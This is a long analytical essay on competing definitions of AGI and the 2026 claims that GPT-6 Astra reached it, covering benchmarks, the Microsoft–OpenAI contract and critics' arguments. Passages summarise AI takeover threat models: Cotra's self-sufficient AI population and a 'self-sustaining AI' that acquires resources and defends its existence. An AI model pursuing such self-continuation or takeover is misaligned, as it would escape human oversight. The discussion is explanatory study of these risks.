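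In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, aliens called tines are each about as clever as a wolf. A pack of four or five can exchange thoughts through high-pitched sound and form one mind as intelligent as a human's. The tines are baffled that humans call a lone individual a person. Suppose engineers built an AI from four programs, each stupid on its own, that became brilliant when connected. The October 2025 definition bans external tools in its memory tests. An examiner who took one program to be the system and the other three to be its tools would disconnect those three and fail the remaining program.

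A more sensible examiner would test the whole pack. Most of the tasks require only a result, so the pack could pass them in its own way. The example mainly shows the need for care in deciding what counts as one system. This already matters because developers combine several models in one product. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe that most definitions of AGI treat intelligence as belonging to one person or one system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, also compares machines with the combined ability of groups, up to all of humanity.

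Deafness is a harder case for the definition. A person born deaf can't transcribe recordings, judge music or remember sounds. These tasks are worth seven points, so this person could score at most 93%, yet few people would doubt that they have general intelligence. A machine that worked only with text and pictures would face the same limit.

Defenders of the definition can reply that a system scoring 100% is generally intelligent, but that one scoring lower might be too. This is a good reply, but it changes what the lower scores mean. Hendrycks and his co-authors present GPT-5's score of 57% as a measure of how far it is from AGI. If other kinds of general intelligence are possible, the score measures only how far GPT-5 is from the human kind.

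### Whether people are general at all

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that humans are a bad example of generality because we are specialists. In their view, evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, such as walking, seeing and planning. These things feel easy to us and chess feels hard, but the reverse was true for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

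Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player of all time. Carlsen is far better than other humans, but it isn't very hard to write a program that beats him. They conclude that he is good at chess only by the standards of a species that is bad at it. They argue that we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. He called brains "extremely general" because, with enough time, memory and data, they could in principle learn anything a computer can calculate. Elon Musk agreed. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no one has unlimited time or memory, so in practice people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

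They are right about the fraction, but most of the possible problems are things like memorizing a table of a billion random numbers, which hardly anyone wants to do. A general education covers many subjects without covering every conceivable one. The chess example is also about how well people do a task rather than how many tasks they can do. A woman who plays chess, drives, runs a business and raises children has a wide range of abilities, even if some machine could do each of these things better.

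Goldfeder and colleagues think a goal for AI should be achievable, consistent and measurable. They reject the October 2025 definition as needlessly narrow, and as inconsistent because it calls human abilities general. They would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system has this if it can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. The measure is how fast the system learns.

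They expect specialized systems to get there first, because a machine with limited resources will do each job less well if it has to do them all. They cite AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, and doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it. But they make an exception for a general system that develops specialized parts internally. This exception makes their prediction hard to disprove, since any successful general system might have such parts.

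Their own goal also has trouble meeting their three requirements. "Any task people can do" still makes people the minimum standard. To measure how fast a system learns, someone has to choose what it should learn, which brings back the list of tasks they wanted to avoid. They also leave open what makes a task useful, mentioning economic value and agreement within society as options. Until someone decides, nobody can tell which tasks beyond human ability count.

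The essay *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* draws nearly the opposite lesson from human limits, and asks for a definition that the average person would meet. It splits the term in three:

- "Strong AGI" can do everything the average person can do on a computer.
- "Weak AGI" reasons as well as a human but may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning.
- "Baby AGI" solves new problems well within the human range, even if it is below average.

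Under this scheme, a system with amnesia could still be weak AGI, and baby AGI already exists, according to the essay. The three labels describe systems with uneven abilities better than a yes or no. But people would probably drop the adjectives, which would leave "AGI" as unclear as before.

### Danger and economic effects before 100%

If a government waited for AGI before regulating AI, it could easily act too late. A system that handles only text can't score more than 70% under the October 2025 definition, but it might still be able to hack a country's power grid. A perfect score doesn't imply this kind of danger either. The science questions, for example, require only what a very good high-school student knows, which is much less than someone would need to know to engineer a virus.

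Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that AGI is only one of several kinds of AI that matter, and they define the others separately:

- **Pandemic AI** can design and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic.
- **Cyberwarfare AI** can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, such as energy grids and financial systems.
- **Self-sustaining AI** can run indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence.
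- **Recursive AI** can do all the research and development needed to create much more advanced AI, without human input.
- **Superintelligence** greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.
- **Replacement AI** makes human labor economically obsolete.

Separate terms are a sensible answer, because people can then discuss whether a model could help start a pandemic without first agreeing on whether it is AGI. But the paper gives ten domains and pass marks only for AGI. For pandemic AI, it cites existing tests of dangerous biological knowledge without saying what score would qualify. Readers who are mainly worried about danger get clearer terms from the paper, but they still need a way to measure that danger.

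Recursive AI may be especially likely to arrive before AGI. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) observes that AI companies once stood out for pursuing general intelligence but have recently converged on coding and AI research. An AI could run a research program without being able to keep a musical beat or recognize a voice. It would probably need to remember what it learned last week, though, and AGI also requires that kind of memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero. Hendrycks and his co-authors think recursive AI could lead to superintelligence. If that happened quickly, the date when a system first scored 100% would hardly matter.

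Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, tries to avoid the term AGI. In early 2026, she proposed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to watch instead for a "completely self-sufficient AI population", one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need to repair power plants, make chips and mine raw materials, presumably with robots. Cotra thought such a population was more likely than not to exist within ten years.

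Cotra chose this milestone because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. She accepts that AIs might take over while they still depended on people for physical work, so we shouldn't wait for the milestone before taking precautions. Whether AI reaches the milestone also depends on how widely companies deploy it. The same software could qualify in a world full of robots but not in one where people still maintained the power stations. Cotra considers this an advantage for forecasting, but it makes the milestone useless for comparing two models released in the same week.

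### Knowing things and learning them

People who share Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills think a list of abilities measures the wrong thing. Goldfeder and colleagues object that a "checklist of fixed competencies" can never be complete, because the number of possible skills is unlimited.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, said on a podcast in November 2025 that "a human being is not an AGI" (quoted in *Bluesky Thread*, 2025). He meant that a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. His example was a superintelligent 15-year-old, who would be a great student but wouldn't know very much yet.

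The October 2025 definition is less open to this objection than it may seem, because its list of abilities includes learning. The paper describes long-term memory storage as the ability to "continually learn new information". In one sample task, the system must format a balance sheet to a new standard that the user discussed with it earlier in the week. In the reasoning domain, the puzzles and the card-sorting test require the system to discover a rule. Memory storage is worth ten points and these reasoning tests are worth five, so a system that had only stored skills could score at most 85%.

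But these tests mostly check whether a system can work out a simple rule or retain something it has seen. None requires it to become good at something difficult, such as carpentry, which takes more than remembering instructions. Sutskever's teenager would lose points for not knowing calculus, despite being able to master medicine in a few years. A machine could score 100% and still be unable to learn a profession that wasn't in its training data.

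Adding a longer test would meet most of this objection without giving up the list of abilities. Examiners could give the machine and a group of adults the same month-long course in an invented language, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, and examiners would need a new language each time because developers could train on the old one. The course would also suit Google DeepMind's framework, which treats learning as a separate faculty.

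### Values in the choice of abilities

*Unsocial Intelligence* describes intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another example. A doctor who calls someone healthy is reporting facts about their body and also judging that it is in a good state. If intelligence works the same way, anyone who lists the abilities that make it up is also deciding what is worth being good at.

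Such decisions are easy to find in the October 2025 definition. It gives a point for judging music but none for calming a crying baby, and it gives speed the same weight as reading and writing. The list also draws on human intelligence tests, which critics have long accused of being unfair to disabled people and some racial groups.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also point out that many definitions treat intelligence purely as skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. This assumption is so common that people rarely notice it. A definition could instead include the ability to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing, and perhaps to object if it isn't. An AI built to meet that standard would be quite different from one that does whatever its designers want. The October 2025 definition includes questions about everyday morality, but a system gets no points for turning down a bad assignment.

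None of this shows that the list is wrong. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to values in a definition, but they want those values acknowledged and a wider range of people involved in the decision. Hendrycks and his co-authors do some of this when they discuss the limits of their weights and their English examples. They are less open about why these abilities are worth having in a machine, and only a fairly small group of experts had a say.

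Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, go further and ask researchers to give up AGI as the main goal of their field. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use the same word and wrongly assume that they agree.
- Vague goals lead to experiments that can't prove anyone wrong.
- Researchers present political and ethical choices as purely technical ones.
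- Money, fashion or luck determines which goals the field adopts.
- Developers call a tool "general" to put off deciding what it is for.
- A small group sets the goals, without most of the people and disciplines affected.

The paper came out eight months before the October 2025 definition, which helps with some of these problems. The definition's written list makes it obvious when two people mean different things by AGI, and it defines what "general" covers. But a score could make the problem of fashion worse. Once a company can advertise 80%, it has a reason to aim for 85%, even if no user needs the extra abilities. The earlier paper's 16 authors similarly fear that Chollet's ARC tests encourage researchers to chase high scores for publicity.

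They admit they can't rule out that a better definition would solve these problems, but they still prefer many specific goals to one big one. They also expect the words "general" and "intelligence" to produce hype however carefully anyone defines them. This is a reasonable argument against organizing a whole field around AGI, but a weaker one against defining the term. Defining something precisely doesn't make it a goal, as the medical definition of obesity shows.

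Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the vagueness is useful to the people who promote the term. They say promises of AGI attract private and public money, distract from present problems and help companies avoid regulation. One of their examples is Eric Schmidt, who said we shouldn't worry about AI's effect on the climate because AGI would solve climate change. Schmidt later co-authored the October 2025 definition with 32 others.

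If vagueness is the problem, a published test should help, because the public can use it to check promises about AGI. An investor who heard in 2025 that AGI was nearly here could look up GPT-5's profile and see that it scored zero for memory. Hanna and Bender are less convincing when they describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words. Developers first train chatbots to do that, but we can't infer much from it about the range of things chatbots can do. Hanna and Bender's suspicion of motives is harder to dismiss, and a precise definition doesn't remove it, because people with a stake in the result can write precise definitions too.

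### Who may set the rule and change it

Somebody has to choose a definition before a law or a contract can use it. Aguilera Briones designed a procedure for comparing the candidates, which he calls DAF-AGI. It gives each definition a grade of low, partial or high on five questions:

1. Does it state a test whose result other people could reproduce?
2. Does it require breadth, either through domains chosen in advance or through tasks the system wasn't prepared for?
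3. Does it say whether the system has to act on its own initiative?
4. Does it specify the standard or the group of people for comparison?
5. Does the rule keep the same meaning over time, with a record of any changes?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain from a verdict, who decides that a system has passed, whether anyone can appeal, and who may revise the rule. The audit doesn't produce a grade, because having a stake in the result doesn't make someone's definition wrong.

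Aguilera Briones sorted definitions of AGI into five families by what they count as an achievement. He then applied them to the claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Family and example | Test | Breadth | Initiative | Comparison | Stability | Is the claim right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks (a composite of common claims) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
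| Paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unclear without evidence that machines are replacing workers |
| Levels of ability (DeepMind's levels) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, the systems are only "Emerging" |
| Human mental tests (October 2025 definition) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, long-term memory is too weak |
| Learning new skills (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, the systems do badly on new puzzles |

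He adds a sixth position, which rejects a single shared definition and so gives no verdict. His example is *Unsocial Intelligence*.

The only family that could support the claim has the lowest grades. This doesn't prove the claim false, since the grades measure how well a definition can settle a public dispute, not whether it describes intelligence correctly. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring himself, and he acknowledges that others might grade differently. For example, he gives the October 2025 definition a high grade for its test because psychologists have standardized the human tests behind it. But that definition leaves so much for the examiner to decide that "partial" seems more accurate by his own rules.

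The audit addresses who may revise a definition, a question the other critics mostly leave aside. Aguilera Briones says that the October 2025 definition's ten domains stay stable partly because its authors don't control the psychological theory behind them. This overstates their distance from the theory, because Kevin McGrew, one of the authors, has revised it himself. The authors also control the weights and how they adapt human tests to machines, and Aguilera Briones found no published procedure for changing either.

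The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI shows why this matters. According to public reports, under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI could initially decide for itself whether it had achieved AGI, although the decision affected its obligations to Microsoft. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, so that the remaining payments no longer depended on reaching a technological milestone. The public documents don't explain why.

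Microsoft and OpenAI could renegotiate because both were parties to the contract. A country that copies a foreign company's definition into its laws has no such power to renegotiate. Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about Latin America, where 19 countries produce about 6.6% of the world's economic output but receive only 1.12% of global investment in AI. He wants countries to have enough expertise to examine an imported definition, decide for themselves whether a system meets it, and refuse a revision they disagree with. He calls this "definitional sovereignty", though he doesn't think each country should write its own definition. He applies the same demands to national governments and companies, which could also bend a definition to suit themselves.

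He discloses that he would benefit professionally if governments adopted this idea. He also suspects that no author is neutral, because everyone able to write a definition of AGI has some stake in the result. He therefore focuses on whether other people can challenge the authors' decisions.

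## Claims in 2026 that AGI has arrived

In 2026, people began to argue about whether AGI, which they had long discussed as a future technology, already existed. Early in the year, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims rest on confusing high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with the real-world flexibility that "AGI" has historically meant.

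Even models that had solved open problems in mathematics didn't persuade the skeptics. Gaming the tests can't easily explain those results, because there were no known answers to train the models on. Marcus made a better argument in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*. He accused people of the fallacy of composition, which here means assuming that a system that is great at some mathematics must be great at everything. He wrote that mathematics suits current training methods unusually well because developers can check answers automatically and generate as many correct examples as they like, which they can't do for military strategy.

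The evidence that models' scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together counts somewhat against this argument. But most of those benchmarks also have answers that a computer can check, so the correlations provide little evidence about work such as managing a team.

### Two announcements without a test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which leaves no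 way to test his claim that OpenAI had reached it.

His colleagues had given other answers. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese business news article whose title asks why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, lists three answers from OpenAI's leaders in ten days. About a week before the release, Time quoted the chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company wasn't quite there, but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would call AGI. At about the same time, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI.

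Jensen Huang of NVIDIA posted "AGI has arrived" three days after the release. Fortune (2026) reported in September that he credited 100,000 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips, after deleting an earlier post that put the number at 300,000. It also reported that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang did have one, but that doesn't make his claim wrong.

This was Huang's second declaration of the year, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out. Only the first, in March, came with a test. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered "I think it's now", then noted that Fridman hadn't said the company had to stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that few AI researchers accept this definition.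 It is more specific than most but also narrower, since one lucky product might be enough to meet it. Running an ordinary business has meanwhile proved difficult. Huxiu mentions an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco and lost $62,000 in its first four months, partly because it fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave carelessly.

Since neither man had named a test in September, the AGI Society checked Astra against more than a dozen that researchers had proposed. It found plenty of evidence on some and none on others. For the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain from how they built it, the society could cite only evidence about earlier GPT models.

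It also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had found the proof and that Astra had formalized and verified it. Both models together might count under OpenAI's charter, which refers to "systems" in the plural, but the October 2025 definition grades one system at a time.

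### The ten-task bet

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Marcus answered Huang within hours. Marcus wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Although Marcus is one of the 33 people who wrote the October 2025 paper, he cited criteria from a bet rather than the paper's definition. He had made the bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on December 30, 2024, sets out the terms. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Marcus and Brundage described four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two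 as work for experts, and four as the limit of what the best humans can do.

| Whom the task would suit | Task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Watch a new film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh and summarize it without making anything up |
| Ordinary adults | Read new novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text |
| Ordinary adults | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the New York Times, without invented facts |
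| Ordinary adults | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases |
| Experts | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
| The best humans | Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction |
| The best humans | Write screenplays that could win an Oscar |
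| The best humans | Make scientific discoveries that could win a Nobel Prize |
| The best humans | Convert proofs written for mathematicians into a form that a computer can check |

Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be "strong evidence" for the "G" in AGI. They left out physical tasks, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the result to depend on progress in robotics. Developers may adapt a system to each task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but they can't enter ten completely separate systems. A panel of judges whom both men accept will decide the result, with the broad discretion it needs to apply criteria such as "engaging" and "persuasive."

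The pass mark is very high. A system that could do every task on the list that Marcus and Brundage expect of ordinary adults and experts would score only six. To pass, it would also have to do two of the four tasks at the limit of human ability, which very few people in history could have done.

Before Astra came out, Marcus wrote that he would be surprised if it scored even five. On the day of the release, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and a genuine advance by several accounts. He said the key question was how robust its abilities were, and he expected "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks. Replies in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, a physics forum thread, quote the rest of the post. In it Marcus, who is one of the bettors and not a judge, remarked that no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten tasks, as far as he knew.

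At least one task looks closer to being solved than he suggested. Before the release, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who originally framed the task of converting human proofs into computer-checkable form, told Marcus that it was not close to being solved. Weeks later, OpenAI reported that Astra had done it for the Navier–Stokes proof. To win that point in the bet, a system has to convert 20 papers out of 20 from different areas of mathematics. But machines might well meet that standard before they can reliably write an obituary, although Marcus and Brundage put the proofs among the hardest tasks for people and the obituaries among the easiest.

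Forrester, a research and advisory firm, accused Marcus of replacing the definition of AGI he had helped write with a more demanding list that partly describes superintelligence. The point about superintelligence is fair. A reader commenting on the original announcement of the bet also wrote that prize-winning books and discoveries would show far more than AGI.

Marcus can't have invented the tasks to exclude Astra, as the charge of moving the goalposts implies. He and Brundage published them almost ten months before the October 2025 definition, and took them from essays Marcus had written in 2023 and 2024. He also couldn't look up Astra's AGI score, because the definition's website lists no scores for any model after GPT-5. He had said only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, which leaves open whether a system with seven could be AGI.

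A better complaint is that Marcus has endorsed two standards and used the harder one. Neither has changed since he published it, but a critic with two standards can dismiss a machine that meets one by citing the other. He could remove the suspicion that he would do this by saying now whether a score of 100% under the October 2025 definition would satisfy him.

Forrester had set its own criteria for AGI in August 2025, 13 months before it applied them to Astra. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. It expected four stages, starting with "competent" AGI, and judged that Astra had reached the first. Astra wrote its own software libraries to solve unfamiliar games, though Forrester found that its learning "dies with the run" and considered it weak at collaboration.

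Publishing the criteria first was good practice, but the first stage is an odd thing to call general intelligence. Forrester describes a competent AGI as one that acts effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which many people would call a narrow system.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November

Much of the case for Astra rested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. AI models scored close to zero on it in the spring. R&D World reports an early top score of 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

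ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reviewed 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning to find out why. The models often identified what an action did but not its purpose. In one game, Opus had identified by the sixth step that one action turned a bucket and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. The models also misidentified new games as old ones such as *Tetris* and *Breakout*. Sometimes they won a level by luck and then applied a false theory of the game to the next level, where it failed.

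OpenAI thought the test conditions were partly to blame. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a harness that let the model GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations instead of losing them. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

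When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it with both the standard harness and an adapted one. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one also keeps its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six reasoning settings, four of which are below.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
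|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapted harness, it hardly mattered how much Astra reasoned. With the standard one, the same model scored anywhere from 17.5% to 62.7%.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the puzzles with the standard harness, and Astra did not meet that condition. The standard harness is also better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface. But it is a strange way to compare a machine with people, because the people who took the test could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, whereas Astra had to rely on its notes. The adapted harness gives the model something closer to that kind of memory.

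The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so people who failed a level didn't affect its baseline. With the adapted harness and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the puzzles, and it acknowledged that this was wrong.

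A score of 100% is also not what an ordinary person would get. ARC Prize states that humans can solve every environment, but it required only that at least two people without special training had solved each one, so any one person may not have solved them all. Determining where Astra ranks among people, as Google DeepMind's framework would require, would take data on how individual scores are distributed.

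By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It gives one score per model without identifying the harness used. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 is close to Astra's result with the adapted harness and far from the 62.7% with the standard one, so the newer models' scores may not show how well they do with the standard harness.

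ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The foundation had said when it launched the test that solving it would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The test's puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people learn to do.

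ARC Prize's plans for its next test are harder to reconcile with that definition. It is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes better AI. Chollet originally wanted to look for tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. Few ordinary people can improve an AI model, so a test of that ability would no longer show whether machines had caught up with ordinary people.

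### Reading 2026 models against the ten domains

The October 2025 definition was meant for judging claims like these, but its website has no entry for Astra or its rivals. Early in the year, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would beat GPT-5's score of 57% with the right software around it, especially on memory, but he highly doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain. He also suspected that even a perfect score wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to benchmark.

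Seven domains account for 42 of the 43 points that GPT-5 missed. The table lists recent evidence on each domain. It is an interpretation, not a score, because hardly any of this evidence comes from the tests that the definition specifies.

| Domain | GPT-5's points out of 10 | Evidence about 2026 models | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | Astra invents useful notation for a game but doesn't carry it over to other tasks | Still the clearest weakness |
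| Speed | 3 | Astra needs about 40 minutes for a computer task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Faster, but nobody has compared it with people |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% | Perhaps four more points |
| Working memory | 4 | In September, Marcus knew of no AI that could properly follow a new film | Unclear |
| Visual processing | 4 | The best models get 96–98% of the simple prompts in Humanity's First Exam right, and misread pictures cause most of their errors | Much better, but not reliable |
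| Auditory processing | 6 | The headline results for Astra include no test of hearing | Unknown |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | GPT-6 scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and Astra nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness | Probably close to full marks |

The evidence is strongest for reasoning. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest it would likely pass the card-sorting test, which GPT-5 failed. The other two points GPT-5 missed were for finding rules in pictures. Whether Astra would earn those is less certain, because a model can solve a colored grid given as text and still fail when the grid is given as an image.

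The hallucination rate should be treated with more caution. A rate of 4.2% would be just within the definition's 5% limit if OpenAI measured it on similar questions. But The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that the figure had changed to 2% during the day, then back to 4.2%. Because the rate is so close to the limit, someone outside OpenAI should run the test.

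The speed figures come from OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, where Astra scored 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. Halving the time for long computer tasks doesn't necessarily make a model faster at what the definition tests, such as reacting to a flash of color or naming what it sees.

Huxiu notes that Astra discards the notation it invents once a task is over, and Forrester found the same about its learning in general. A model that scores zero for memory storage can't score above 90% overall, however well it does in the other nine domains. By this reading, Astra's lack of memory storage is enough to show that it was not AGI under the October 2025 definition. To dispute that, someone would have to argue that notes in a file count as memory, which the definition's test conditions rule out.

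### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, one company had a financial reason to care exactly when AGI arrived. Huxiu describes how Microsoft and OpenAI kept changing how they would decide whether it had.

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI insisted on a clause under which Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology as soon as OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, but the contract didn't define AGI. The clause was meant to ensure that something so important would benefit everyone and not belong to one firm.

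In 2023, when Microsoft committed another $10 billion, the companies reportedly added a second trigger, under which Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Unlike the first clause, this was an operational definition that accountants could more or less apply. But it measured commercial success, and a company could build a highly capable general system and sell it at a loss.

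The October 2025 reorganization, which left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI, added the independent panel of experts. This made the procedure fairer, but the experts would still have had to decide what counted as AGI. In February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the procedure for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same.

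Two months later they removed the trigger altogether. Microsoft's license now runs until 2032 and the revenue sharing until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI. These fixed dates need no interpretation, but they are unrelated to what machines can do.

Huxiu does not infer a motive from this history, since companies have many reasons to rewrite a contract. But the change made Brockman's words less consequential. Before April, an expert panel would have had to confirm a formal declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would have lost something as a result. In September, he could welcome reporters to the AGI era without anyone being entitled to check the claim. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it.

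### Why people disagree more as machines improve

Huxiu also argues that the disagreement itself proves AGI hasn't arrived, because the dispute would disappear if a machine had crossed the threshold. That would be true if everyone used the same threshold, but they don't, so we should expect people to disagree most when machines are close to AGI.

Twenty years ago, people with very different definitions of AGI could all agree that it didn't exist. Suppose three people would call a system AGI when it reaches 40, 60 and 90, respectively, on some scale of ability. When the best system is at 20, all three say it isn't AGI, and they may not notice that they mean different things. At 70, two say it is AGI and one says it isn't. They agree again only when a system reaches 90.

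The people Musser interviewed in September 2026 set very different thresholds for AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas counts even the first large language models as AGI. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher now at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, would not count a system that has to read the whole internet first. He expects a truly intelligent machine to be more compact than a person and to learn better from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, who helped give AGI its name, had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and lacked a creative spark.

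They may all be right about what Astra can do. Bach judges a system by how efficiently it learns and Agüera y Arcas by how many kinds of task it can attempt, so a new benchmark score is unlikely to change either man's mind. The two could use the October 2025 definition to settle their disagreement only if both agreed to it.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who had early access to GPT-6, uses the term "Jagged AGI" for systems that are far ahead of people in some ways and behind in others. According to Huxiu, he found that GPT-6 could work on one complex project for days. He had it build a website where visitors can walk through the Library of Alexandria as it was around 250 BC, read the scrolls and compare historians' theories of how it was destroyed. But Huxiu also reports that the model can handle tasks of up to 12 hours alone if it only has to succeed half the time, and up to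 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time.

The label describes these systems well, and it lets people call a machine general while acknowledging its serious weaknesses. But it is incompatible with the October 2025 definition, under which a system with even one serious weakness isn't AGI.
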